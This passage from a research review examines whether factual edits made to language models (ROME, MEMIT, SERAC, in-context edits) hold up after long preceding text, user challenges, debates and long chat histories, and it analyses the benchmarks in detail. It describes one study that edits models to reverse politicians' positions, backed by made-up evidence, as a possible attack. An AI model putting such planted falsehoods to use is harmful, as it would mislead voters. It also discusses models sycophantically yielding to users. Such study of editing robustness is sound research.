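| Dialogue with unrelated exchange | 58.1 / 18.0 | 80.5 / 8.3 | 93.4 / 6.7 | 48.8 / 11.2 |

Nearly every edit worked without added text, so the accuracies are close to retention rates. Only about 56% of ROME's edits still worked after 300 words about the subject. Yan and colleagues found a much higher rate, 90%, after 512 tokens of random text, but the two studies scored answers differently and used different versions of Llama 2.

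Knowledge Neurons, another method in the comparison, helps explain the gap. It installed the new answer in only 2.3% of cases, so the edited model was probably close to the unedited one. The unedited model completed 31.8% of the direct questions with the original answer, while the Knowledge Neurons model gave the original answer 50.8% of the time after related text. The text therefore seems to have made the original answer easier to recall, even though the answer had been deleted from it. ROME reverted to the original answer in 26.3% of cases, about half as often as Knowledge Neurons gave it, so the ROME edit still suppressed many of the original answers. At least 18% of ROME's outputs contained neither answer, so reversion accounts for only part of the loss.

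Added length had little effect on the weight edits here. The extra passage roughly doubled the amount of text, but ROME lost only another 4 points and MEMIT about 1, and reversion became slightly less common. In the dialogues, the unrelated exchange raised ROME's accuracy by 1.4 points and lowered MEMIT's by about the same amount. On the 13B model, the extra passage raised ROME's accuracy from 53.9% to 58.7%. However, Ma and colleagues always kept the related text, and in the Wikipedia version they kept it next to the question, so their results don't show what unrelated text does alone.

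SERAC lost much more accuracy, falling from 70.9% to 42.2% when the unrelated passage came before the question. The system cuts long inputs from the left, which keeps the question, but SERAC's classifier has to recognise it among many words unrelated to the edit. Ma and colleagues attribute SERAC's failures mostly to this classifier.

Missed edits may not fully explain the drop. When the classifier misses an edit, the original model answers, and after text like this it would give the original answer about half the time. SERAC lost 58 points with both passages in place, so missed edits alone should have produced a reversion rate of around 29%, but the actual rate was 13.9%. When the classifier does recognise an edit, a second network with only 160 million parameters writes the answer, and it may also have handled long inputs badly.

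The in-context edit did best, but its results were less consistent. On CounterFact, it did better with both passages than with the related one alone, for no obvious reason. On zsRE, the extra passage lowered its accuracy from 93.9% to 73.5%, possibly because it separated the stated fact from the question.

The weight edits also did much worse on zsRE. After related text, ROME's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 20.9%, and MEMIT's from 92.5% to 40.3%. After a dialogue about the subject, ROME's accuracy was 15.1%, but its reversion rate was only 0.8%, so the great majority of outputs contained neither the edited answer nor the original one. This may be partly because the scoring ignores everything after the first sentence, and a model in a conversation often doesn't start with the answer.

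Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) introduced CHED, a benchmark for such hints, in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B, success fell from 90.9% to 72.7% when one sentence before the prompt mentioned something linked to the original answer, such as the iPhone when the answer was Apple. Random sentences did less harm. In one example, the model attended most to the word "iPhone", and "Apple" gradually re-emerged in the later layers. This is what one would expect if the hint competes with the edit in those layers.

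Tests on these datasets may understate the problem. Ma and colleagues found that CounterFact and zsRE mostly concern obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get hundreds or thousands of views a month, while those for subjects in ordinary question-answering datasets get tens of thousands. Models recall popular facts better, and edits to those facts failed more often on reworded questions. The researchers didn't repeat this comparison with long texts, but a document should also bring back the original answer more easily when the fact is popular.

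### Questions that don't name the subject

Ma and colleagues also changed the form of the question. In the fill-in-the-blank version, a language model rewrites the fact as a longer sentence with a gap, for instance one in which the Dehkhoda Dictionary uses "the \_\_ language as its primary mode of communication". In the pronoun version, the question becomes "The language of it is", and the subject's name appears only in the preceding text. The percentages are again accuracy and reversion for Llama 2 7B on CounterFact:

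| Question | Text before it | ROME | MEMIT | In-context edit (IKE) | SERAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blank | None | 66.7 / 8.1 | 73.4 / 5.5 | 97.8 / 16.8 | 1.4 / 28.6 |
| Fill in the blank | Related text | 24.7 / 24.8 | 43.9 / 15.7 | 98.3 / 15.9 | 0.4 / 26.5 |
| Pronoun | Related text | 21.3 / 34.9 | 39.6 / 27.3 | 83.5 / 8.7 | 5.3 / 43.4 |
| Pronoun | Unrelated, then related text | 20.2 / 29.1 | 37.8 / 23.8 | 92.3 / 7.3 | 3.2 / 39.8 |

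The form of the question can lower scores as much as the text before it. Without any added text, ROME scored 33 points lower on the fill-in-the-blank version than on the direct question. Related text lowered its score by another 42 points, about the same drop as on direct questions. SERAC failed almost completely on both forms. With pronouns, its reversion rate after related text (43.4%) was almost the same as that of the Knowledge Neurons model (43.3%), which suggests that SERAC's classifier missed nearly every edit, so the original model answered.

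ROME's low score on pronouns makes sense because the edit changes what the model retrieves at the last token of the subject's name. A direct question contains that name, so the edit takes effect a few words before the answer. If the question uses a pronoun, the edit can take effect only where the name occurs in the passage. The model then has to work out what "it" refers to and bring the edited information forward from there.

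Ma and colleagues didn't move the name while keeping everything else the same, so it is only an inference that the information fades over the distance between the name and the question. Adding an unrelated passage made little difference to ROME or MEMIT, but that passage goes before the related one and so doesn't widen this gap. In the dialogues, the unrelated exchange can fall between the name and the question, and accuracy there fell only from 27.1% to 24.9% for ROME and from 44.7% to 41.9% for MEMIT.

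Their attempts to fix the problem suggest that the missing name matters more than the distance. On a sample of 1,000 facts, the ROME-edited model answered 21.0% of the pronoun questions correctly after related text. Accuracy rose to 36.8% when the edited model first rewrote the question to include the name, and to 67.0% when a separate model, GLM-4, first identified which fact the question asked for. Direct questions reached 74.0% with GLM-4's help, so most of the difference between the two kinds of question disappeared even though the long passage was still in the prompt.

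Another fix changes the edit itself. Ma and colleagues added related text, unrelated text and dialogues, each cut to 100 tokens, to the prefixes that ROME uses to compute its key and value. This raised accuracy on direct questions after related text from 55.6% to 71.8%, but raised accuracy on pronoun questions only from 21.0% to 29.0%. Averaging over longer texts should bring k\* closer to the keys that a document produces, but it can't help much when the question doesn't contain the name.

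Pronouns reduced accuracy much less with fine-tuning. FT-M, which trains one layer on the new answer, scored 90.6% on direct questions after related text and 85.7% on pronoun questions. The drop may be small because nothing in the method ties the change to the subject's name. The drawback, as in the tests of step-by-step instructions, is that a fine-tuned model may also give the new answer to questions about other subjects.

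### Varying the length alone

Dai and colleagues come closest to a test of length by itself. They used MEMIT to install 200 CounterFact facts at once, then put prefixes of different lengths before the prompts. Accuracy fell as follows:

| Tokens before the prompt | Llama 2 7B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.50% | 99.50% |
| 5 | 84.15% | 90.35% |
| 10 | 80.35% | 84.25% |
| 50 | 77.40% | 85.10% |

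Llama 2 lost 14 points with the first five tokens and only 7 more with the next 45. DeepSeek had no further loss between 10 and 50 tokens. Distance alone doesn't explain these losses, because five tokens should then have made almost no difference. Longer prefixes still did some further harm. In a second comparison, MEMIT's accuracy fell from 84.75% with 5 tokens to 66.5% with 200 on Llama 2, and from 94.2% to 82.25% on DeepSeek. On Qwen2.5 7B, the same increase lowered MEMIT's accuracy by only about 4 points, so the effect also depends on the model.

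These losses are larger than those Yan and colleagues found for single MEMIT edits after 512 tokens. The most likely reason is that Dai and colleagues made 200 edits to the same weights, so a shifted key can pick up many other changes. Dai and colleagues similarly argue that edits interfere when the similarities between subjects' keys don't match the similarities between the changes those subjects need. If two subjects have nearly the same key but need very different changes, one matrix can't easily provide both.

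Dai and colleagues compared the ten facts with the worst mismatch to the ten with the least. With 5 tokens before the prompt, accuracy on Llama 2 was 46% for the worst group and 94% for the best. With 50 tokens, it was 45% and 90%, so length made little difference within either group. But the groups are small, and the paper gives no accuracy for them without a prefix, so the worst facts may already have been failing. The paper's theorem covers only keys that haven't moved, so only this experiment supports the link to preceding text.

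The paper's method, EAMET, optimises the changes so that they are as similar to one another as their keys are. Its accuracy fell by at most 7% as the prefix grew to 200 tokens. The improvement suggests that interference between edits, rather than the length of the text, caused at least part of MEMIT's loss.

Experiments with artificial prefixes also suggest that length matters less than content. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026), researchers trained sequences of input vectors, which don't correspond to readable text, to make MEMIT-edited models return to their original answers. Two vectors worked substantially better than one on all three models, but using 32 or 64 brought no consistent improvement, and on Llama 3 the 64-vector prefix did noticeably worse. The results show that some original answers could still be recovered after editing, even with a very short input. Since the researchers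 optimised the prefixes to undo the edits, the results don't show how often an ordinary document would do so.

No published experiment seems to vary length alone over thousands of tokens. The tests of weight edits described here stop at around 600 words, and most of them used Llama 2, which can process only 4,096 tokens at a time. Zeng and colleagues compared documents of different lengths, but only in a rewriting task. A cleaner test would keep the edits and questions fixed and put increasing amounts of unrelated text before each question, from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. Repeating the series with text about the subject would measure the effect of hints at each length. The test would also need questions about unedited facts, because a very long input can make a model worse at recalling those too.

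## Edited facts over many turns of conversation

Each message in a conversation lengthens the prompt, so anything that weakens an edit in a long document can also weaken it in a chat. But the number of turns alone is a poor guide to whether an edit will persist, because turns differ in how they relate to the edited fact. Suppose a model has been edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

If the user spends ten messages on pasta recipes and tax forms before asking where the Eiffel Tower is, those messages add distance but don't hint at the original answer. A model that then answers "Paris" has lost the edit.

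If the user asks about Gustave Eiffel, the view from the top and the 1889 World's Fair, these related questions bring up facts that the edit left unchanged and that point to Paris. If accuracy then falls, the model's other knowledge has outweighed the edit, and one well-chosen question may lower accuracy as much as ten.

The user can also challenge the edited fact by insisting that the tower is not in Rome. If the model then gives the edited answer less often, the cause may only be sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with users who contradict them. Models can do this even with facts that nobody has edited.

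### Ten turns about something else

Huang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization*, tested edits over unrelated conversation turns. Personalization Editing, their method, uses ordinary editing methods to write a user's preferences into the model's weights. The subject of the edit is a topic, and the new object is what the user wants. For a user with a severe peanut allergy, the edit links "restaurants" to "peanut-free".

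The test adapts PrefEval, a benchmark that checks whether chatbots remember preferences stated earlier in a conversation. The researchers insert up to ten turns from a large collection of real chats, then ask a question for which the preference matters. For instance, the user with the allergy asks for authentic Thai restaurants to try on an upcoming trip to Thailand. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judges whether the reply acknowledges the preference.

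Edited models acknowledged the preference at a high rate through all ten turns. When the preference was in the prompt instead of edited into the model, the rate fell below 20% by the eighth turn.

In the prompting condition, the user states the preference first, so every inserted turn widens the gap between the statement and the question. The editing condition has no such gap because the preference never appears in the conversation. Unrelated text can still disturb an edit, but it did little harm to ROME's CounterFact edits in Yan and colleagues' test. The comparison therefore shows an advantage of edits over a preference stated once, at the start. Restating the preference before every question would also remove the gap.

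The inserted turns are written in advance, so the test doesn't include the edited model's own earlier replies. In a real conversation, the model would have written half of the text before the question, and any mistakes it made there could affect later answers.

### What an acknowledgment proves

The judge must answer "Yes" if the reply shows any awareness of the preference, so a reply that mentions the allergy and then recommends a dish with crushed peanuts would pass. The acknowledgment rate therefore doesn't measure whether the reply follows the preference, which is what matters for an allergy.

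A model's answer might also match a user's preference by accident, but this can't explain much of the result. Thai cooking uses a lot of peanuts, so a model with no information about the user might still warn about them. However, prompted models were given the preference once and still ended up below 20% on the same questions. Unless stating a preference makes a model less likely to mention it, the accidental rate must also be below 20%.

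How useful the edit is depends on whether the preference comes to mind when the user doesn't name it. Huang and colleagues tested this separately, without any inserted turns, on a set of short questions they wrote for the purpose. If the user's favourite food is ice cream, the direct question is "What's my food preference?" and the implicit one is "What should I have for dessert tonight?" These are the success rates for 100 preferences on Llama 3 8B:

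| Method | Direct question | Reworded question | Implicit question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer (FT-M) | 100% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 100% | 99% | 89.7% |
| ROME | 98% | 26% | 4% |
| GRACE | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| Preference in the prompt | 74% | 73% | 3% |

Models edited with ROME or GRACE almost never produced the preference when the question was implicit. ROME probably failed for the same reason it has trouble with pronouns, since the dessert question doesn't contain the words "food preference". The question about Thailand does contain "restaurants", the word the peanut edit is attached to, so a multi-turn test built from questions like that is easier to pass than one in which the user never names the topic.

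The researchers install each preference under several synonyms so that it comes up more widely. In their example, they install a love of cycling under "hobby" and also under "pastime", "pursuit" and "recreation", with nine wordings of the answer. Most of the gain comes from the first three synonyms.

More triggers also make the edit more likely to take effect where it shouldn't. Eight of the nine questions in the cycling example are about "your" pastime or "your" favourite activity, and one is about "my" hobby. When a user types "your", the question is about the model. An edit trained on these questions could lead the model to answer that it enjoys cycling itself, or to recommend a bicycle to someone shopping for a friend.

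The checks for side effects would not reveal this, because they are four general tests of knowledge and reasoning. The edited models scored about the same on them as before. Llama 3 8B, for example, solved 62.0% of a set of school mathematics problems before editing and 62.1% after FT-M. None of them includes questions about restaurants or hobbies in a situation where the preference is irrelevant. A model that brought up peanuts in every conversation about food would do well on these tests, and it would also have a perfect acknowledgment rate after ten turns. Ruling that out would require asking the same models about restaurants for a different person, or about the history of restaurants, and counting how often peanuts come up.

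### Conversations that approach the fact from the side

Ma and colleagues had an edited model hold live conversations related to the edited fact. The user could react to what the model said, unlike in their test that placed a ready-made dialogue before a single question. They used MEMIT to install false facts in Llama-2-7b-chat, one at a time, and kept 50 successful edits. GPT-4 played the user for up to five rounds.

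The instructions given to GPT-4 illustrate the strategy with an edit that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player instead of a basketball player. The user first asks what Jordan is famous for, to confirm that the model accepts the edit. The user then asks about closely related things that lead back to Jordan, such as whether the model has heard of the king of basketball. Finally, the user asks which sport Jordan played. Human annotators then read each conversation.

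In 38% of the conversations, the model first gave the new answer, then denied it and reverted to the original. In another 22%, it denied what it had said about the new answer but settled on neither answer. Only 36% of the conversations showed no confusion. Since every edit had worked at the start, this last figure is close to a retention rate. With only fifty conversations, the estimate is imprecise, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 24% to 50%.

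One edit changed the author of the novel *Misery* from Stephen King to Richard Dawkins. GPT-4 approached the edited fact through a related one, Dawkins's profession. The model correctly identified Dawkins as a biologist, but then contradicted its earlier answer about who wrote *Misery* and went back to King.

The edit changed the author the model retrieves for *Misery* but left its other information about Dawkins intact. Once the model has called Dawkins a biologist, the conversation contains a reason to doubt that he wrote a horror novel. The model can still answer "King" because the edit suppressed the old association without erasing it. Ma and colleagues describe this more generally, saying that every edited fact has neighbours whose scope overlaps with its own, and that the model has conflicting information in the overlap. When they gave the unedited model the same example, it kept naming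 the true author even when the user expressed doubt.

Reverting may be reasonable here, since a person who believed that Dawkins wrote *Misery* might also reconsider when reminded of his profession. False facts make such conflicts almost unavoidable, whereas a true correction should fit better with the rest of the conversation. But Ma and colleagues show one case in which the edit replaced an outdated fact with the current one, and the model still reverted after several turns.

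The annotators also found obvious hallucinations in 78% of the conversations. One model wrote that the United Kingdom borders China across the Pacific Ocean. In 16% of the conversations, the model called a real person or thing fictional. For instance, it described the actress Ellie Kemper as a character played by Elizabeth Banks. Ma and colleagues suggest that the model invents such details to support a confused answer or to avoid giving one. The invented Paul Guimard in the LEME articles looks like a similar way of avoiding an answer.

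The 78% is the rate for edited models, and it's hard to say how much of it is due to editing. Llama-2-7b-chat also makes things up without any edit, and Ma and colleagues had no matching set of 50 conversations with the unedited model.

The reversion rate also needs careful interpretation, because GPT-4 was not behaving like an ordinary user. It was told to find out whether the model was confused and to induce conflicts. It was not allowed to suggest either answer directly, but a question about the king of basketball comes close to doing so, and the final question in the Jordan example offers both sports as options. Some of the 38% may therefore be reversions that GPT-4 prompted by reintroducing the original answer.

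At first sight, the result also clashes with Ma and colleagues' own test on ready-made dialogues, in which MEMIT still gave the new answer 81.6% of the time. But that test asks one question and scores one reply, while the live conversation gives the model up to four further opportunities to contradict itself. If each opportunity carried the same risk as the single question, and the risks were independent, the share of conversations without a failure would be

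$$0.816^4 \approx 0.44$$

This is not far above the 36% that the annotators found. The calculation is rough, because the two tests use different facts and real failures are unlikely to be independent. But it suggests that individual questions in the live conversations may not have been much harder than those in the ready-made dialogues.

### Ten challenges in a row

HalluEditBench, the benchmark from Huang and colleagues' 2024 study of editing as a way to correct hallucinations, contains the longest series of challenges. After the model answers the question used for the edit, the user challenges it up to ten times. Each time, the user says that the original answer is wrong and asks for a "Yes" or "No" on whether the edited fact is true. For an edit that corrects the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago from Pierrepont Hill to El Cerro del Aripo, the user asks whether El Cerro del Aripo is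 the highest point. The score for each turn is the share of "Yes" replies.

How scores changed as the challenges continued depended on the model as much as on the method. On Llama 2 7B, every method's score dropped sharply. On Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the scores for ROME and MEMIT stayed fairly high and almost level. In-context editing and GRACE scored best on the plain question but held up poorly under challenge. Fine-tuning with LoRA also did badly, so changing the weights does not guarantee that an edit will withstand challenges.

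A level curve here doesn't prove that the model has kept the fact. The question names the new answer, and the right reply is always "Yes". A model that agreed with everything would score 100% on every turn without having learned anything about Trinidad. To detect this, the test would also need to ask whether Pierrepont Hill is the highest point, and subtract one rate from the other:

$$D = P(\text{yes}\mid\text{new answer named}) - P(\text{yes}\mid\text{original answer named})$$

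Suppose two edited models each reply "Yes" to El Cerro del Aripo 90% of the time after five challenges. If the first also replies "Yes" to Pierrepont Hill 10% of the time, D is 80 points, and the model clearly distinguishes the two hills. If the second replies "Yes" to Pierrepont Hill 85% of the time, D is only 5 points, and its 90% score mostly reflects a tendency to agree. HalluEditBench's generalization test includes both questions that call for a "Yes" and questions that call for a "No", but its description of the challenge test includes only the "Yes" questions.

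A falling curve is just as ambiguous. The challenge starts by telling the model it was wrong, which pushes a compliant model towards "No", and then mentions the new answer, which may push it back towards "Yes". A "No" could mean that the model has returned to Pierrepont Hill, that it would now name a third mountain, or that it is only agreeing with the challenge. An open question at the end of the conversation would show which of these had happened.

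Repeating the challenge may also flatten the curves. By the tenth round, the user has named El Cerro del Aripo ten times, so the model no longer has to recall it. If its earlier replies remain in the conversation, a model that has answered the same message with "Yes" three times can continue the pattern. The first one or two challenges are therefore more informative than the tenth.

The early drop for GRACE probably has little to do with pressure. Rewording a question is often enough to make GRACE fail, so a challenge may not trigger the edit. For in-context editing, pressure is a more plausible cause, because the new fact is one sentence in the prompt and the user's denial is another, closer to the reply.

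### Challenges that state the original answer

In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) instead use challenges that include the original answer. Each edit reverses one recorded position of an American public figure, such as Donald Trump's opposition to higher taxes on the wealthy. The researchers treat these edits as a possible attack because someone could use them to distort the information voters get from a model.

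After standard edits, models often stated the new position without evidence, or followed it with evidence for the opposite one. After a ROME edit, for example, Mistral 7B said that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to gun ownership and then cited her support for a ban on assault weapons. To avoid this, Cao and colleagues first install the reversed position and ask the edited model for supporting evidence, which it makes up. They then edit the original model, using the position and the invented evidence together as the new answer.

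They tested two versions of this method in 200 conversations with three turns. The user first asks for the person's position. The second message says that the person is widely known to hold the original position and asks why the model claims otherwise, and the third makes the same objection in other words. GPT-4.1 gives each reply 2 points if it maintains the new position with consistent evidence, 1 point if it maintains the position without such evidence, and 0 if it retreats. The average scores were:

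| Model | Method, with evidence | First question | First challenge | Second challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ROME | 1.71 | 0.65 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | FT-M | 1.92 | 0.31 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | ROME | 1.84 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
| Mistral 7B | FT-M | 1.92 | 1.01 | 0.51 |

On Llama, essentially every reply had abandoned the edited position after two challenges. The other scores are harder to interpret because they combine whether the model keeps the position with whether it supports it. An average of 0.57 could mean that 57% of the replies kept the position without any good evidence, or that only about 29% kept it, all with good evidence. For an average score m of 1 or less, the share of replies that kept the position is between m/2 and m. So after the first challenge, between 33% and 65% of ROME's edits on Llama still held.

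Cao and colleagues offer two explanations. The methods install an edit using a single, neutrally worded question, so a hostile conversation is very different from what the edit was designed for. The model may also be sycophantic. Challenging the unedited model on positions it states correctly would help separate these explanations. If it also abandoned those positions after two messages, the edit would not be the cause.

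In another of their tests, the challenge is the user's first message, which gives some indication of whether the earlier conversation matters. On Llama, ROME scored 1.21 and FT-M scored 0.67, about twice as high as when the challenge came second. On Mistral, ROME scored about the same in both tests (1.05 and 1.09), while FT-M scored higher in the conversation (1.01, compared with 0.65). Scores were therefore higher in one case and lower in two when the model had already stated the new position, so the number of turns alone doesn't predict the outcome. The two tests also used different samples, so small differences are unreliable.

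The edits also had wide side effects. On Llama, FT-M with evidence reduced the score for the same person's positions on other issues from 1.73 to 0.36, and for other people's positions on the same issue from 1.74 to 0.27. The score measures agreement with the true position, so a low value means that the edit changed positions it wasn't meant to change. The preference edits would need a similar check, since testing only the edited fact can't distinguish a robust edit from one that has spread to related facts.

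### A four-turn debate

A user who argues is a stronger opponent than one who repeats an objection. In Slocum and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4 debated the edited model over four turns, aiming to point out contradictions that the false fact creates and to persuade the model that the fact is false. The researchers compared the same three ways of installing a fact as in their practical tasks: a persuasive system prompt, AlphaEdit, and training on synthetic documents.

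Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept their false beliefs through the debate, and often tried to convince Claude that it was wrong by citing details from those documents. Prompted models had readily used the same facts in practical tasks, but often abandoned them in the debate. AlphaEdit also scored low after the debate, but it had done poorly without any opposition, so this doesn't show that the debate destroyed a working edit.

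The trained models most often abandoned false claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They were less likely to abandon more plausible ones, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 or that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.

Training on documents probably helps in a debate because the documents supply background and evidence as well as the answer, and the model can use these to respond when Claude raises a contradiction. A model edited with a single sentence has only that sentence to use, and everything else it has learned supports Claude's side.

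Even after a model has been trained on a new fact, whether it treats that fact as true depends on the task. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it. So a model can use a new fact in one message and reject it in the next, even if its weights haven't changed and there is little text in between.

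The scoring may make the trained models look somewhat firmer than they were. The judge decides whether a reply fits the false fact or the true one better, and the researchers discard replies too ambiguous to classify. Evasive replies under pressure are therefore excluded instead of lowering the score. In 22% of Ma and colleagues' conversations, the model ended up settling on neither answer, and a rule like this might have excluded many of those conversations.

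### Why the results are compatible

These results contradict one another if they all measure the same quantity. Preference edits lasted ten turns, while most of the MEMIT edits failed within five. ROME resisted ten challenges on Llama 3, but an improved version collapsed after two on Llama 3.1.

Besides being tested with harmless turns, preference edits have the advantage of no strong original answer to compete with, because a model has no earlier belief about what its user likes to eat. The MEMIT edits had to suppress an original answer such as Stephen King, and the conversation then moved towards that answer. An edit to the author of *Misery* might also survive ten unrelated turns, but the preference test can't show whether it would.

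Sycophancy is a simpler explanation for the gap between the two challenge tests. In HalluEditBench, the user names the new answer, so a model that tends to agree with the user appears to keep the edit. In Cao and colleagues' test, the user names the original answer, so the same model loses the edit. Its score could therefore stay level in the first test and fall to zero in the second.

The strength of the model's original answer may also contribute to the difference. HalluEditBench uses only facts that the model got wrong before the edit, many of them obscure, whereas Cao and colleagues reverse only positions that the model already knew. Maintaining an edited height for a hill in Trinidad is much less demanding than maintaining that Trump favours higher taxes on the rich. Slocum and colleagues found the same dependence on plausibility within a single experiment. Their debates also involved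 a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 40,000 documents per fact, while Cao and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one paragraph of evidence.

The ranking of methods also depends on the kind of turn. In another test, Ma and colleagues followed a CounterFact answer with a message that doubted it, in some cases stating the original answer. With the in-context edit, Llama 2 7B then gave the new answer 1.3% of the time, compared with 93.6% after a dialogue about the subject. With MEMIT, the rate fell less, from 81.6% to 24.2%. The in-context edit was the best method when the conversation only concerned the subject, but the worst of the successful methods when the user objected. One of the two doubting prompts exaggerates the effect because it includes an apology written as if the model had said it.

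A challenge from the user doesn't always weaken a weight edit more than a related dialogue does. On the 13B version of Llama 2, the model edited with MEMIT gave the new answer 58.7% of the time after a doubting message and 51.8% after a dialogue about the subject. A larger model might be less likely to change its answer when a user doubts it, or better at connecting the dialogue with its stored knowledge of the original fact. Either would change the relative effects of the two kinds of turn, so a result for one can't stand in for the other, even with the same method and facts.

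## Corrections stated in the conversation and needed much later

As a conversation goes on, an in-context edit gets further from the question that depends on it. In Ma and colleagues' tests, such edits held up better than edits made with ROME or MEMIT, but only a few hundred words of related text came before the question. Over ten turns of unrelated chat, preferences stated in the conversation did far worse than those edited into the model.

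Suppose a user is planning a novel with a chatbot. In the third message, the user says that the story's Eiffel Tower stands in Milan. In the twentieth, the user moves it to Rome. Forty messages later, the user asks which airport a character should fly to in order to see the tower. The right answer is Fiumicino, near Rome, and the model has to do three things to reach it:

- Find the correction. The question doesn't mention Rome, so the model has to connect it with the twentieth message. If it finds only the third message, it will suggest Malpensa, near Milan. If it finds neither, it will suggest Charles de Gaulle, near Paris.
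- Choose the latest value. A model that takes both messages into account may still settle on Milan and suggest Malpensa.
- Override its weights. Even if the model has worked out that the user wants Rome, most of what it learned in training about visiting the tower points to Charles de Gaulle.

A wrong answer therefore doesn't show which step failed. If the model answers Malpensa, it may have missed the correction or chosen the older value despite it. If it answers Charles de Gaulle, it may have missed both messages or favored the location stored in its weights over what the user said. Asking the model to list everything the user has said about the tower's location would help distinguish these cases.

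If F, L and W stand for success at finding the correction, choosing the latest value and overriding the weights, then

$$P(\text{Fiumicino}) = P(F)\,P(L\mid F)\,P(W\mid F,L)$$

so a model that succeeds 90% of the time at each step gives the right answer only 73% of the time. (This ignores lucky guesses.) Most experiments cover only one or two of the steps. Tests of stated preferences, for example, mostly leave out the third.

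### Finding the correction

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, the benchmark behind the ten-turn test of preference edits. The user states a preference at the start, such as a dislike of jazz. Up to 300 turns from unrelated real chats follow, or about 103,000 tokens. The user then asks a question, such as what to do in New Orleans, that an ordinary answer would probably address in a way that violates the preference. Another model, Claude 3 Sonnet, checks whether the reply is helpful and respects the preference, so merely mentioning the preference is not enough.

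Accuracy fell from about 80% to below 30% with five turns between the user's preference and the question, and from 30 turns on it was close to zero for all six models in the main test. Zhao and colleagues also tested three stronger models on questions about restaurants, with and without a reminder. The reminder is a sentence before the question that tells the model to consider the user's earlier preference, without repeating it.

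| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After ten turns, a reminder with no new information raised Gemini's score from 7% to 91%, so Gemini could evidently still find and follow the preference. Without the reminder, it mostly answered as if the user had never stated one. After 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude, but it still helped o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers. All three models date from 2024, so the percentages probably understate what current models can do.

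Models find a correction much more easily when asked for it directly. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a prompt with up to 7,000 invented measurements of drug compounds, then asked for one by naming the compound, the target and the kind of measurement. Average accuracy was 99% or 100% at every prompt size, even when the facts filled 97.5% of the model's 200,000-token context window. GPT-4o, an older model, answered no questions correctly with 3,000 facts. Each measurement had only one value and the compounds were invented, so nothing stated earlier in the prompt or stored in the model's weights conflicted with the right answer.

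Indirect questions are harder. *Harnessing the Unseen* (Fu, Shahgir et al., 2025) tested them by hiding a made-up sentence about a writer's favourite thing in long, unrelated text. With three distracting facts also in the text, Llama 3.1 8B scored 99% when it only had to retrieve an inserted fact, but 67% when the question identified the writer only by a book they had written. Part of the drop came from the 32-token limit on answers, since doubling it raised the score to 74%. The airport question is also indirect, because it isn't a question about where the tower is.

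### Choosing the latest value

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests models with 78 questions about facts that change during a long chat history. In the standard version, each history has about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens. Users often reveal a fact while asking about something else, such as a car purchase while asking for help with insurance. In one case, a user gives a personal best of 27:12 for a five-kilometre run and months later mentions a time of 25:50 in passing. No model learned this user's running times in training, so a model that answers 27:12 must have taken the outdated time from the conversation.

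Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, report how often this happens with Qwen3-4B, a small model. They compared MemoryOS, which retrieves chunks of the history that resemble the question, with their own system, P-Mem. P-Mem retrieves single turns and also records, as messages arrive, which value replaces which. If it retrieves two turns and one replaces the other, it can drop the older one. The table gives accuracy first and the rate of outdated answers second:

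| System | Relevant sessions only | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| MemoryOS | 66.7% / 22.6% | 60.3% / 19.4% |
| P-Mem, keeping older turns | 75.6% / 19.6% | 69.2% / 23.6% |
| P-Mem, dropping older turns | 76.9% / 5.4% | 65.4% / 10.9% |

When the systems kept the older turns, about a fifth of their answers were outdated, whether the history had two sessions or nearly fifty. The presence of the older value seems to cause these errors, and the amount of surrounding text matters little. Qin and Lu's main result, a fall in outdated answers from 19.4% to 10.9%, compares two different systems. Within P-Mem, dropping older turns lowered the rate from 23.6% to 10.9%, a difference of at most ten answers on 78 questions.

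Other systems also leave many of these questions unanswered or wrong. In *MINDSET*, Dutta, Tummala and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of handling the history on the same 78 questions. Their own system scored highest, at 69.2%, and ordinary retrieval scored 64.1%. They don't report how many of the wrong answers were outdated.

Qin and Lu found far more outdated answers in a much shorter text, a stream of false facts in which later entries replaced earlier ones without notice. With all 6,000 tokens in the prompt, Qwen3-4B gave the old value for about 80% of the replaced facts they could check. When a program retrieved the twelve most relevant facts and numbered them by order of arrival, the rate fell to 6%. Without the numbering, the rate was 38%, so in many cases the prompt must have contained the current fact, but the model failed to identify it as the later one.

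Retrieval removes information about order because it ranks passages by how closely they match the question. This does more harm when a fact changes often. In another test, Qin and Lu mixed descriptions of one object's moves with descriptions of four other objects' moves, and the model had to name the first object's current location. It was always right after one move, but its accuracy fell to 73% after two moves, 43% after four and 25% after eight. When the model saw the moves in the order they happened, it was still right 94% of the time after eight. A system that retrieves old messages should therefore at least sort them by date.

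An older value sometimes helps. Zhao and colleagues put a conflicting preference earlier in a 100-turn conversation and found that models followed the later preference more often than when it was the only preference stated. They suggest that stating several preferences draws more attention to preferences in general. The result probably differs from LongMemEval's because the questions differ. In PrefEval, the main failure is not considering the preference at all, and another mention of the topic makes that less likely. When a question asks directly for a running time, the model doesn't need the extra mention, and the older time only competes with the newer one.

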